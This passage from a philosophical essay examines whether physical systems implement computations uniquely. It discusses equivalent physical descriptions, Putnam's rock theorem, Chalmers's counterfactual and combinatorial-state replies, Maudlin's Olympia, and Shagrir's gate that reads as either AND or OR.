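and a standard rule turns it back into the equations above. William Rowan Hamilton's version uses positions and momenta, and replaces the two equations for acceleration with four for how fast each position and momentum changes. Weatherall reports that philosophers dispute whether the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions are really the same theory. For the question of computation it hardly matters. As long as all three versions use *x*₁ and *x*₂, they have the same two parts with the same link between them, and differ only in notation.

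Hamilton's version makes broader changes of variables easy. A canonical transformation replaces the positions and momenta with new variables while preserving the form of his equations. It can mix the variables of different particles, and even positions with momenta. Changing to *u* and *v* is one example, once we rescale them and choose matching momenta. Another describes the two masses using two angles that change at constant rates and two numbers that never change. A canonical transformation changes only the notation if each new variable depends on a single old part, but it can change the organisation if it mixes the parts.

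An extreme case uses the system's starting positions and momenta as the new variables. These never change, so nothing happens in the new description. Time appears only in the rule that converts the starting values into the present ones.

Quantum mechanics has a similar pair of descriptions. In the Schrödinger picture, the state changes while the mathematical objects that represent measurable quantities stay fixed. In the Heisenberg picture, those objects change while the state stays fixed. The swap is a simple analogy. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 at the start, then *a* = 1 after one step. We can get this value by changing the state from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and reading *a*, or by leaving the state at (0, 1) and defining *a* after one step as the starting value of *b*.

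A mapping based only on the state would yield a computation in the Schrödinger picture and none in the Heisenberg picture. That seems to be a fault in the mapping rather than a fact about computation. If the mapping instead uses the values of the quantities, which are the same in both pictures, then the pictures differ only in notation. The same reply works for a description in terms of starting values.

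### Dividing a quantum system

A more serious difficulty arises when someone has a quantum system and no list of its parts. Dawid and Franzmann (2025), in *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory*, discuss a system with four energy levels, which they describe in three ways. It can be a single undivided object. It can also be two qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states each, or it can be two different qubits. The last two descriptions split the same Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how the system changes, in different ways:

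*J*σ₁ᶻσ₂ᶻ + *h*(σ₁ˣ + σ₂ˣ) = *h*μ₁ᶻμ₂ᶻ + *J*μ₁ˣ + *h*μ₁ᶻ

The σs belong to one pair of qubits and the μs to the other. In the first pair, the qubits interact with strength *J* and a magnetic field of strength *h* acts on each of them. In the second pair, the qubits interact with strength *h* and a field of strength *J* acts on the first qubit. The second qubit's μ₂ᶻ component never changes, but it influences the first qubit, much as *s* influenced *a*. Both descriptions have two interacting qubits, but they are organised differently.

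Dawid and Franzmann conclude that at this stage we cannot tell what the system really is. They add that this question rarely comes up in a laboratory because physicists who assemble a system from known parts already have a division into those parts. A system that comes as a whole has no built-in division.

Perhaps physics can still single out one way of dividing a system into parts. In familiar systems, each part interacts directly with only a few others, and physicists call a description with this property local. *Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) argues that if a quantum system has a local description, its energy levels almost always determine a unique one. Quanta Magazine's *The Two Faces of Space-Time* illustrates the idea with two pendulums. Two angles and two velocities give the state of the pair, so we can draw the state as a point moving through a four-dimensional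 space. The problem is to work out where the axes were by watching only the point. For the great majority of quantum systems, every choice of axes leaves each part interacting directly with all the others, so very few systems have a local description and far fewer have two.

This is the best evidence in the section against the second half of premise 3. The number of parts that interact directly is a physical fact, and it may rule out nearly all of the astronomically many divisions. The two pairs of qubits are exceptions, but nobody has shown that brains are exceptions too.

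However, when Cotler and colleagues call a division "unique", they count two divisions as one if a transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged turns the first into the second. In *What makes you an observer?* (2025), Stoica counts such divisions separately and finds infinitely many sets of positions and momenta that obey exactly the same equations. In 2025 Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio proposed a way to single out one division by using the system's state as well as its Hamiltonian. In *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026), Stoica replies that their division cannot be both invariant and compatible with what physicists observe. He compares their method to fixing the masses of the elementary particles by hand and then claiming that the masses emerged.

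Both sides can be right about the mathematics. The divisions that Stoica adds have the same parts list and the same rules of interaction, so they don't turn a swap into a controlled-NOT. They differ in the state they assign to each part, which matters if the parts make up an observer.

### When space itself changes

If location decides which parts are real, then *a* and *b* are better candidates than *s*, and the two masses are better candidates than *u* and *v*. But some physical theories have equivalent descriptions that give conflicting accounts of space.

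In string theory, a string can move around a small circular dimension and can also wrap around it. If the circle has radius *R*, measured in units of a standard string length, a string with *n* units of momentum that wraps around *m* times has a squared mass of *n*²/*R*² + *m*²*R*², plus a contribution from its vibrations. Exchanging *n* with *m* and *R* with 1/*R* leaves the mass unchanged. For example, the first two terms are ¼ + 36 for a string with *n* = 1 and *m* = 3 on a circle of radius 2, and 36 + ¼ for a string with *n* = 3 and *m* = 1 on a circle of radius ½. Physicists call this symmetry T-duality. It extends to every other measurable quantity, so no measurement could show which radius is correct.

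Gauge-gravity duality, which Juan Maldacena discovered in 1997, relates a theory of a universe with gravity to a theory without gravity in one fewer dimension. We can picture the second theory as describing the boundary of the first universe. A black hole in the larger universe corresponds to a cloud of quantum particles in the smaller one. Two objects at different depths in the larger universe need not correspond to things in different places in the smaller one. If both descriptions are equally good, we cannot use location to decide which parts are real, and a change of description can completely change the causal organisation.

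The duality is still a conjecture, although physicists have a lot of evidence for it. It also applies to universes with a negative cosmological constant, while ours seems to have a positive one, and nobody has a lower-dimensional description of a brain. Chalmers offers organisational invariance as a law of our world, so a duality that holds only in other universes wouldn't refute it. But the duality does show that the appeal to location is a substantial assumption about our universe and doesn't follow from what a physical description is.

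### Do dual theories describe one reality?

Premise 3 also assumes that equivalent descriptions describe the same reality. Philosophers of physics have discussed this assumption at length because dual theories often look so different. De Haro and Butterfield hold that two dual theories share a common core, which is a theory with its own states, quantities and dynamics, and that each dual adds specific structure to this core. For example, Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics seemed to be competing theories in the 1920s. In 1932 John von Neumann showed that both were versions of a more abstract theory, which is now the standard form of quantum mechanics.

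Two dual theories describe one reality in two ways if we interpret only their common core, but different realities if we also interpret the structure specific to each. De Haro and Cinti think a proof of duality never settles by itself whether the theories describe the same reality, because they must also apply to the same part of the world. Position and momentum descriptions of a quantum particle meet this condition. The descriptions related by the duality that Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found in a simple model of a magnet do not, because one describes a hot magnet and the other a cold one. Some dualities hold for only part of the world. For instance, electric and magnetic fields can trade roles in empty space, but not where there are electric charges, unless magnetic charges exist too.

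Butterfield (2018), in *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories*, stresses how different duals can be. His example is a theory of bosons that is dual to a theory of fermions, the two basic kinds of particle. Weatherall reports Butterfield's view that duals can make incompatible claims even after translation. On this view, a circle of radius *R* is not a circle of radius 1/*R*, even if the masses match. Dean Rickles thinks such conflicts are illusory because both duals describe the same underlying structure. Read and Møller-Nielsen are more cautious and would not call two duals physically equivalent until someone has spelled out what the world would have to contain for both to be true. Le Bihan and Read survey the options, using "duality" for any two theories that make the same predictions.

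Part of the difficulty is that no formal test of equivalence is generally accepted. Weatherall proposed one that represents a theory as a network, with the theory's models as points and the relations between models as arrows. Two theories are equivalent if their networks match in a way that preserves their predictions. In *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), he doubts this test because such a network may not capture all of a theory's structure. His review describes an extreme case from Laurenz Hudetz, in which a second network has featureless points and arrows chosen to match the first. Counters A and B raise much the same problem.

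Dawid and Franzmann object that the common core approach loses what connects a theory with observation. Physicists need subsystems to describe a measurement, but different divisions of a quantum system into subsystems count as duals, so the common core cannot include any particular division. It contains only the state of the whole universe and its dynamics. De Haro and Butterfield replied privately that the core could include a division if all the relevant translations preserved it. Dawid and Franzmann answer that which translations are relevant then depends on physicists' judgement. They propose realism about the theory's full structure, but hold that particular objects and parts exist only relative to observers. They insist that observers don't freely choose these parts, because the dynamics of the universe and our place in it determine which parts we find.

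These positions have different consequences for the equivalence criterion, at least if it requires the right causal organisation. If only the common core is real and it has no parts, nothing real has that organisation. If each dual describes a different reality, there is a fact about which parts exist, so the criterion can give a definite answer about pain, but that answer might depend on a fact that no experiment could reveal. If parts exist only relative to observers, the criterion seems circular, because the organisation of parts is supposed to make something a conscious observer, but an observer is needed to determine what the parts are. Dawid and Franzmann could avoid the circularity by counting any suitable physical system as an observer, conscious or not, but they would then have to identify that system before dividing the world into parts.

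## Putnam's theorem and the conditions meant to block it

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam proved that every open system implements every automaton without inputs and outputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, which includes nearly everything. Equivalent descriptions keep all the information about a system, but Putnam's proof uses much cruder mappings, which only have to match what the system did during one stretch of time.

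### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Putnam's first premise is that an open system is never in the same total state twice. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks constantly reach it and leave it slightly different at each moment. Chalmers accepts this premise and notes that the theorem would be striking even if it held only for systems that never repeat a state.

Consider a rock during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s₁ be the set of total states the rock goes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Since the rock never repeats a total state, these sets don't overlap.

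Now take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. If it starts in A, it must go through the sequence ABABABA. Let the rock be in physical state *a* whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in physical state *b* whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Physical state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
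| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock does what the automaton's rule requires. For a different automaton, we only need to group the sets differently. If A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to itself, the sequence is ABCCCCC, so s₁ stands for A, s₂ for B, and the other five sets for C. The method works for any automaton of this kind and for any length of time.

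The groups look contrived, but two quick objections to them fail. Each of *a* and *b* is a fixed set of total states, and Putnam uses the time only to pick out its members, so it is wrong to object that *a* and *b* change over time. The second objection is that a real physical state cannot group such different conditions together. Sprevak (2012) replies in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that many respectable physical states do. For example, a rock can have the same thermal energy in countless arrangements of its atoms.

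Searle's claim that his wall was running WordStar is a looser version of the same idea. As Sprevak retells it, a wall has more than 10²⁵ atoms in constant motion, so some pattern in their activity almost certainly matches the word processor's. A reasonable objection is that Searle doesn't specify the pattern. Putnam's method does, and it also works for small objects.

### What the rock would have done

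Chalmers replies that the rock matches only a trace of the automaton, the list of states the automaton goes through on one run. To implement the automaton, the rock must also meet the counterfactual condition, and it fails in two ways.

First, the transitions that did occur were not reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a total state that belongs to none of the seven sets. Putnam argued that being in *a* does cause the rock to go into *b*, because someone who knew the laws of nature and the conditions at the rock's surface, including those during the next minute, could work out what came next. Chalmers thinks including the next minute's conditions is cheating, since the claim is then hardly more interesting than saying that the next state is fixed once we fix the next state.

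Second, an automaton's rule covers states that the automaton does not visit. If C leads to D under the rule, but the automaton enters neither state on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. We could choose some unused total states of the rock to stand for C and others for D, but we would have no reason to expect the first group to lead to the second.

Putnam had anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals and objected that they rely on a vague notion of how similar two possible worlds are. Chalmers's condition requires that a system in *a* go into *b* in all or nearly all circumstances, however it came to be in *a*, which doesn't involve judging how similar possible worlds are.

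### A clock and a dial

According to Sprevak, many philosophers thought that counterfactuals decisively refuted Putnam's argument, and Chalmers at first said that they were enough to block it. He later found a way around his own counterfactual condition.

The construction uses two common kinds of parts. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that has many possible states and stays in the one someone sets, such as a mark on a rock. For example, an automaton might have three states, where A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. The table gives this automaton's state for each combination of clock and dial states.

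| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

On the actual run, the dial is at 1. State C never comes up in the first row, so the second row starts with C. As the clock advances, the system moves one place to the right, and the next entry is always the one the rule requires. The same would have been true with the dial at 2. The mapping therefore covers every transition, including those that don't occur, and the transitions are as reliable as the clock. Larger automata need more rows, and Chalmers avoids a problem at the right-hand edge of the rows by supposing that the clock never runs out of states.

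Even the warming rock would meet the counterfactual condition if someone strapped a wristwatch to it.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. They can only follow a fixed series of states that eventually loops. A wind-up toy could do the same, whereas a person would have acted differently in other circumstances.

### A record of every input

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs. He argued that a system with a given input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If he is right, functionalism reduces to behaviourism, since the internal workings of a mind would make no difference.

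The clock and dial do not respond to inputs, so they do not support this claim. But Chalmers shows that a complete record of the inputs can replace the clock. For example, a running total for parity has two states, "even" and "odd", and we can compare it with a tape that only stores the bits. If the bits 1, 0 and 1 arrive, the tape reads 1, then 10, then 101. We can map every tape with an odd number of 1s to "odd" and every other tape to "even". Whatever is on the tape and whichever bit comes next, the longer tape will map to the correct state. The tape therefore meets every counterfactual, even though the parity is worked out only in the mapping.

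In Chalmers's example, one automaton outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A device that implements the first also implements the second with an input record and a dial added. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this type. If minds depended on such automata, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

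### States built from components

His remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states are lists of components that can all affect one another. Counter A, for example, has two components, its left and right switches. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and every combination of component values must lead to the correct transition.

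A combinatorial automaton is harder to implement than an ordinary one only if the parts of its state must occupy separate regions. Sprevak points out that we can encode any list of whole numbers as one number by using them as the exponents of successive primes. The list (1, 2), for example, becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18, and factorising 18 gives back the list. An ordinary automaton can therefore have the same states and transitions as a combinatorial one. Without separate regions, anything with the right four-state loop would implement counter A, because we could define "left switch on" to mean "the count is 2 or 3".

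If the regions must be separate, a large automaton is very hard to implement by accident. A rule is reversible if no two states lead to the same state. A device with two switches has 4! = 24 reversible rules. Six of them go through all four states in a single loop. Four of those have counter A's organisation, if we allow either switch to play either role and either position to count as "on", and the other two have counter B's. A reversible rule picked at random would therefore give the device counter A's organisation one time in six.

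A counter with ten switches counts from 0 to 1,023 in binary and then starts again. There are 1,024! reversible rules for its 1,024 states, or about 10²⁶⁴⁰. We can match the ten switches to the ten digits in 10! ways and choose which positions stand for 1 in 2¹⁰ ways, which gives about 3.7 billion mappings. The chance that a random reversible rule matches the counter under any of these mappings is less than 1 in 10²⁶³⁰.

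Someone might still design a false implementation by extending the trick with the tape. Since each component can depend on all the others, every region would need a record of every region's previous contents. With three regions, each record would at least triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps it would be at least 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original length. With 10¹¹ regions, one for each neuron in a brain, each record would contain at least 10⁸⁸ symbols after eight steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could implement a complex automaton in this way. He thinks the definition should exclude such a system even if it could exist, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

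### A kitchen scale that tests for primes

Mallah argues in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that this growth protects the definition only when runs are long or computations are large. Suppose eight weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 grams sit beside a scale, and each has its own spot on the pan. The reading, from 0 to 255 grams, shows exactly which weights are on the scale. Each weight stands for a binary digit, 1 if it is on the scale and 0 if not. The pointer is mapped to "prime" if the reading is a prime number and to "not prime" otherwise.

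The digits and the answer have separate regions, and the mapping is correct for all 256 combinations of weights. By Chalmers's definition, the scale tests for primes, although it only adds weights. If the absence of the 16-gram weight and the absence of the 1-gram weight each stand for 1, even the empty scale computes that 17 is prime. The computation takes only one step, but the object that falsely implements it is ordinary.

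Mallah's solution is to require that each component's physical state reveal no more about the earlier values that produced it than the component's own value does. A lamp that lights up for primes passes, because it shows only that the number was prime. The pointer fails because it shows which prime it was, and the parity tape fails for the same reason. A second rule is that one component's physical state must not reveal the present values of the others. Together the two rules also exclude the clock and dial. The rules resemble the information requirement that Anderson and Piccinini proposed.

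Mallah admits that the rules are too strict in places and adds exceptions. For example, if the lamp's brightness varied very slightly with the number, he would divide brightness into ranges and ignore differences within a range. This wouldn't work for the scale, because prime and non-prime readings alternate along it.

Sprevak offers a broader counterexample, in which he divides an object into adjacent regions. By Putnam's theorem, each region implements any finite-state automaton. If we treat whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs, he argues, the regions together implement any combinatorial-state automaton. This seems to skip a step, because Putnam's theorem matches each region only to the states it actually went through. To meet the counterfactual condition, a region would also have to respond correctly to every combination of states its neighbours could have been in, which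 is what makes the records grow so fast. Sprevak says that adding the counterfactuals "is not hard", but he doesn't show how.

### Robots with the unused code removed

All these answers to Putnam rely on transitions that never happen. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that such transitions cannot affect what a system feels.

Bishop begins with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone applies a brake. If we know that the brake will stay off, the wheel goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and Putnam's method lets any simple counter match it. The same is true of a computer program if we know all its inputs in advance. Bishop needs to match only one trace, so he avoids the enormous growth in size.

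Suppose that robot R1 is looking at a red square and has a bright red experience because of the program it runs. Robot R2 goes through the same series of computational states, but gets them from a rock by Putnam's method. If the counterfactual condition matters to experience, R2 experiences nothing. Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, converts R1 into R2 in small steps. Wherever the program could branch, he deletes the branch it does not take. For example, if the input is 1, he can replace "go from state A to B if the input is greater than 0, and to C otherwise" with "go from A to B".

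Every robot in the series goes through the same states and reports the same red square. If R2 sees nothing, the experience must fade or vanish somewhere in the series. But each robot differs from the next only in code that neither runs. Bishop finds it implausible that such code could affect an experience, so he concludes that R1 and R2 experience the same thing. In that case, anything that can match a trace has the experience too, including a cup of tea, and "little pixies are dancing everywhere". He thinks this is absurd and rejects the assumption that running a program is enough for R1 to see red.

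Peter Fletcher objected that giving the right answer once isn't enough for a machine to recognise a word, because it must also give the right answers for other words. Bishop replied that recognising words is an ability, whereas having an experience is not. This is a good reply, because having an ability obviously depends on what would happen in other circumstances, and it is not obvious that being in pain does.

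According to Bishop, Chalmers objects that R1 responds to its input while R2 runs like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by imagining that R1's camera memory gets stuck on an image of a red square. R1 can no longer respond to what is in front of it, but its program runs exactly as before, so its experience should not change.

This answer doesn't seem to work. The fault cuts the program off from the world, but the program is intact and would still respond correctly if the memory changed. Chalmers makes a similar point about someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed. Their brain would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve, so it still implements an automaton with inputs.

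### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already imagined a machine that separates activity from counterfactuals more clearly. He uses a Turing machine, which reads and changes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Suppose that a toothache occurs whenever such a machine runs a certain program on a certain tape. A machine called Klara runs this program using a row of water troughs as its tape, each either full or empty. Maudlin rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right on this run. If the run returns to an earlier trough, he places a second trough further along and joins the two with a pipe.

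Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, with an arm that moves along the row and fills or empties each trough just as Klara would. So far Olympia computes nothing of interest, because the arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained. He therefore adds a copy of Klara for each step of the run, frozen in the state Klara would be in at that step, with a block of wood jamming its gears. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. The float moves only if the water level is wrong for that point in the run. The chain then pulls out the block, the arm stops, and the copy of Klara takes over.

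Olympia would now behave correctly whatever the troughs contained, so it implements the same program as Klara. But on the toothache run, the arm sweeps across the troughs and none of the copies moves.

Maudlin derives a contradiction from three claims: (1) running this program on this tape is enough for the toothache, (2) nothing can have a toothache without performing some nontrivial computation, and (3) whether there is a toothache at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. By (1), Olympia has a toothache. If someone disconnects the copies, only the arm is left, so by (2) the toothache disappears. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by (3) the toothache can't disappear.

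Disconnecting the copies isn't even necessary. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, not touching them, so that the copy would jam again as soon as it started. Or the chains could slowly rust until they were too weak to pull out the blocks. The toothache would stop once the metal was in place or the chains were too weak, although nothing in the machine had begun to move differently.

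Maudlin rejects the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness. His argument does not rely on the intuition that water and wood cannot feel pain. He thinks a brain made of pipes might well be conscious, and that the right computational structure might even be necessary.

### Do idle parts matter?

The usual reply is to deny the third claim, or to deny that the activity is the same when the counterfactuals differ. Maudlin answers the second reply with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, it follows the same path for the same reasons, even though a ball launched differently would now go somewhere else. He also imagines that a scanner records a pattern of firing in a person's brain, someone cuts a connection that was not involved in the pattern, and the scanner then records the same pattern again. A computationalist might have to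 say that the person was conscious only the first time.

Mallah replies that an idle part still has a function because it obeys the laws of motion even when the forces on it cancel out, so it would move if those forces changed. On this view, experience depends on a system's whole physical state, not just on its moving parts. The position is consistent, but it implies that a piece of metal could stop a system from feeling pain without touching anything.

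Mallah can deal with the cut connection more easily. He suggests that a system may have the same experience if it implements a computation closely related to the original. A computer with a fuse that would blow on certain inputs still computes normally on the rest. But he warns against treating a trivial computation as a close relative of a complex one, and Olympia with all its copies jammed performs only a fixed series of steps. If he is right, experience must disappear somewhere between cutting one connection and jamming every copy, and he doesn't say where. Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

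To answer Bishop, Mallah imagines a surgeon removing parts of a brain without replacing them. By extraordinary luck, the remaining neurons keep receiving exactly the signals the missing ones would have sent, so they work as before and cannot register any loss. Eventually only a few neurons are left, surely too few for the original experience. Experience can therefore shrink without the person noticing. If so, R2's unchanged report of a red square does not show that it sees red.

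A computationalist who gives this answer can no longer use the fading qualia or dancing qualia arguments, since both assume that a rational person cannot be so wrong about their own experience.

Chalmers has another option that lets him keep both arguments. He assumes that beliefs depend on functional organisation, which Bishop's deletions change and the surgeon's chips preserve. The stripped robots may therefore lose their beliefs along with their experiences. If so, they are not wrong about what they see, whereas Joe would be. This is probably the better answer to Bishop, but it means code the robot never runs can affect what it believes as well as what it feels.

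Computationalists cannot simply agree that idle parts are irrelevant, because matching a trace would then be enough to implement a computation, and the rock would again implement everything.

### Which regions?

Even if idle parts matter, Chalmers's definition still needs a way to divide a system into components. He stipulates that components must occupy separate regions, but adds that there are alternatives. Sprevak shows that real computers do not always meet this requirement. Some early computers stored many bits as pulses travelling through a single tube of mercury. A system could also use different radio frequencies in the same place for different components.

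Computers often move data around in memory during a computation, so Chalmers considers requiring only that components be independent in some sense that doesn't involve separate places. The obvious candidate is that every combination of their values must be possible. But the variables of the swap that is also a controlled-NOT meet this condition under either description, and both descriptions satisfy every counterfactual.

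The ten-switch counter shows how much the choice of regions matters. If we can divide a device's states into ten bits in any way we like, every device that goes through 1,024 states in a single loop has the counter's organisation. This raises the chance that a random reversible rule matches the counter from less than 1 in 10²⁶³⁰ to 1 in 1,024, which is the fraction of reversible rules that produce such a loop.

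Mallah avoids using space in his definition, partly because he thinks what counts as a computation should not depend on the physics of our universe. But his rules limit what can be learned from physical variables, so they need a list of those variables. He provides this list by giving each physical system "a fixed state structure", which in classical mechanics could be the positions and velocities of its particles. For the two masses on springs, this favours the positions of the masses over the sum and difference of those positions, but only by assumption.

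## Whether computation needs an interpreter

Mallah's rules begin with a fixed list of physical variables. Even with the same list, people can group a variable's values in different ways, and an ordinary device can then carry out several computations at once. Some critics conclude that a device computes only because somebody interprets it. Others think the device itself determines which groupings are acceptable.

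### A gate with three voltage ranges

Shagrir describes a logic gate with two input wires and one output wire, each at a voltage between 0 and 10. A voltage is low if it is under 2.5, high if it is over 5, and middle if it is in between. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

If we count high as 1 and everything else as 0, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If we count low as 0 and everything else as 1, the output is 0 exactly when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate.

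| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low (AND) | Middle grouped with high (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both readings hold for every possible pair of inputs, so they meet the counterfactual condition. Each input and output has its own wire, which satisfies Chalmers's requirement for separate regions. Neither reading needs a clock, a dial or a record of past inputs. Both use voltage, which engineers also use to describe logic gates.

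An interpreter has to use the same grouping for a whole circuit, but the two computations can still match at some gates and differ at others. Shagrir adds a second gate whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. It computes AND under either grouping. A row of four gates that alternates this gate with the original computes AND, AND, AND, AND under one grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other.

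The added gate can also be in two states of the same computation at once. With 3 volts on each input, it computes "0 AND 0" under one grouping and "1 AND 1" under the other. A machine built from such gates could run one program on two sets of data at once, in the same wires. Shagrir argues that if running the right program is enough for a mind, the machine would have two minds, and one might see a red ball while the other sees a blue one.

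### New names or new groupings

Exchanging the names 0 and 1 also turns AND into OR. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so after the exchange it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) gives the larger example of a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. There are eight ways to label one position of each part "true" and the other "false", and each gives a different logical function. He holds that all eight are equally valid.

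The eight readings differ only in names. The pointer takes one position for three of the four settings and the other position for the fourth, whatever names we choose. A defender of computation can therefore answer, as with the repainted brass wheel, that without the names there is only one computation.

That answer doesn't work for the three-range gate, because only one of the gate's two readings treats low and middle voltages as the same state. But AND and OR are a poor pair of examples, since swapping the names 0 and 1 turns one function into the other. Shagrir offers another gate that is supposed to compute XOR under one grouping and NAND under the other, but the gate he describes doesn't quite do this. NAND must output 0 when both inputs are 1. If middle counts as 1, then a middle input and a high input are both 1, yet his gate's output for them is high, which is also 1.

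A small change fixes the example. The output is now high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. Grouping middle with low gives XOR, and grouping middle with high gives OR. XOR outputs 1 for two of the four input pairs and OR for three, so no swap of the names 0 and 1 turns one into the other.

With four voltage ranges, an engineer could combine any two functions. In one reading, ranges 3 and 4 would mean 1, and in the other, ranges 2 and 4 would. Each voltage would then carry two independent bits. But this looks like two computers that share their wires, and Chalmers already accepts that a machine running two programs at once might have two minds. The three-range gates are harder to split into two computers, because a high voltage means 1 and a low voltage means 0 in both readings.

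Mallah's information rule allows both of these readings because it makes an exception for voltage differences within a range. The AND reading passes if the ranges are 0 to 5 and 5 to 10, and the OR reading passes if they are 0 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 10. Without such an exception, his rule and Anderson and Piccinini's would seem to exclude these readings, because the voltage reveals more than the digit does. For example, when an AND gate outputs 0, one of the inputs may have been 1, but a low output in the original three-range gate shows that both inputs were 0. The exception also covers ordinary gates, whose exact voltages probably reveal a little more than their digits do.

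### Looking for the answer outside the gate

Perhaps the gate is really a three-valued device, and AND and OR are just coarse summaries of what it does. The philosopher Matthias Scheutz gives a central role to the automaton that captures a system's whole causal structure, once a physical theory has fixed how to group its states. Shagrir accepts that the three-valued description is the most detailed one, but anything that fits it is also an AND gate and an OR gate. He thinks it would be ad hoc to stipulate that only the most detailed automaton counts for having a mind, because a person would then lose their mind if some of their neurons came to have three stable states instead of two. This may not follow, since the new automaton might also be sufficient for a mind, but it would be odd if such a small change in the neurons mattered so much.

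Gualtiero Piccinini proposes to determine what the gate computes by looking at what its output does. If the output drives a motor that turns only above 5 volts, the gate computes AND. Shagrir replies that another motor might turn slowly on a middle voltage and fast on a high one, and we would then have to decide whether turning slowly counts as movement. We could instead define inputs and outputs by their exact physics, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person. Computational sufficiency also claims that the automaton is sufficient by itself, which would be false if its surroundings helped determine whether there is a mind.

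In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (2022), Hemmo and Shenker argue that the surroundings could not settle the matter anyway. Their argument draws on statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of matter in bulk by the behaviour of its particles. A microstate is the exact physical state of a system. A macrovariable is a feature that many microstates share, such as temperature, or whether a certain voltage is above 5 volts. We can sort the microstates of a gas by infinitely many macrovariables. We notice only a few because our senses and instruments respond only to those, but the others are just as real.

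On this account, a computation requires a physical process and a choice of which macrovariables stand for 0 and 1. According to the multiple-computations theorem, some systems complex enough to perform computations implement more than one during a single process. This theorem is much weaker than Putnam's, and Hemmo and Shenker regard it as uncontroversial.

Suppose we connect a meter to a laptop to find out which computation it is really performing. The meter responds to some of the laptop's macrovariables and not to others, so it seems to select one computation. But the meter also has many macrovariables. Electromagnetic forces between the devices may link one pair of macrovariables, while gravity links a different pair. To say which pair counts, we need something else to select one of the meter's macrovariables, and the same question arises about that further selector. Replacing the meter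 with a person looking at the screen doesn't help, because a brain has many macrovariables too.

### One brain and many minds

If a mind is a computation, and a brain implements many computations, the brain seems to have many minds. Hemmo and Shenker call this the many-minds problem. They mean that the whole brain has several complete minds at once, not that different parts of it have minds of their own. They think this conflicts with experience, since each of us seems to have just one mind.

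That evidence is weaker than it looks. Shagrir points out that if several minds shared a brain, one need not be aware of what another experiences. Without access to one another, each would seem to itself to be alone.

Hemmo and Shenker's solution is the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of physical state. Some of the countless macrovariables of a person's brain are identical with that person's experiences. Nothing outside the brain has to select these, so the regress stops. On this view, the laptop seems to run a word processor because the macrovariables involved in word processing are the ones that affect the person's experiences.

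This solves the problem by giving up premise 1. A computation may still be a convenient description of a mind, but it no longer makes anything a mind, and a system with different physics cannot have the same experiences. Hemmo and Shenker also have to say which macrovariables are special. Physics gives no basis for choosing them if, as they hold, all macrovariables have the same status in physics. They could reply that an identity is a basic fact that needs no explanation, but we would still need a way to discover it.

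### Which number is the computer thinking of?

Stoica argues that a computer can't even think unambiguously of a number. A simple case is a counter that goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. If we rename each state by adding 1 to it, so that 3 becomes 0, the counter still follows the same rule. A run that started at 0 under the old names started at 1 under the new ones. So when the counter is "thinking of" 2 under the old names, it is equally thinking of 3 under the new ones, and two further renamings give 0 and 1.

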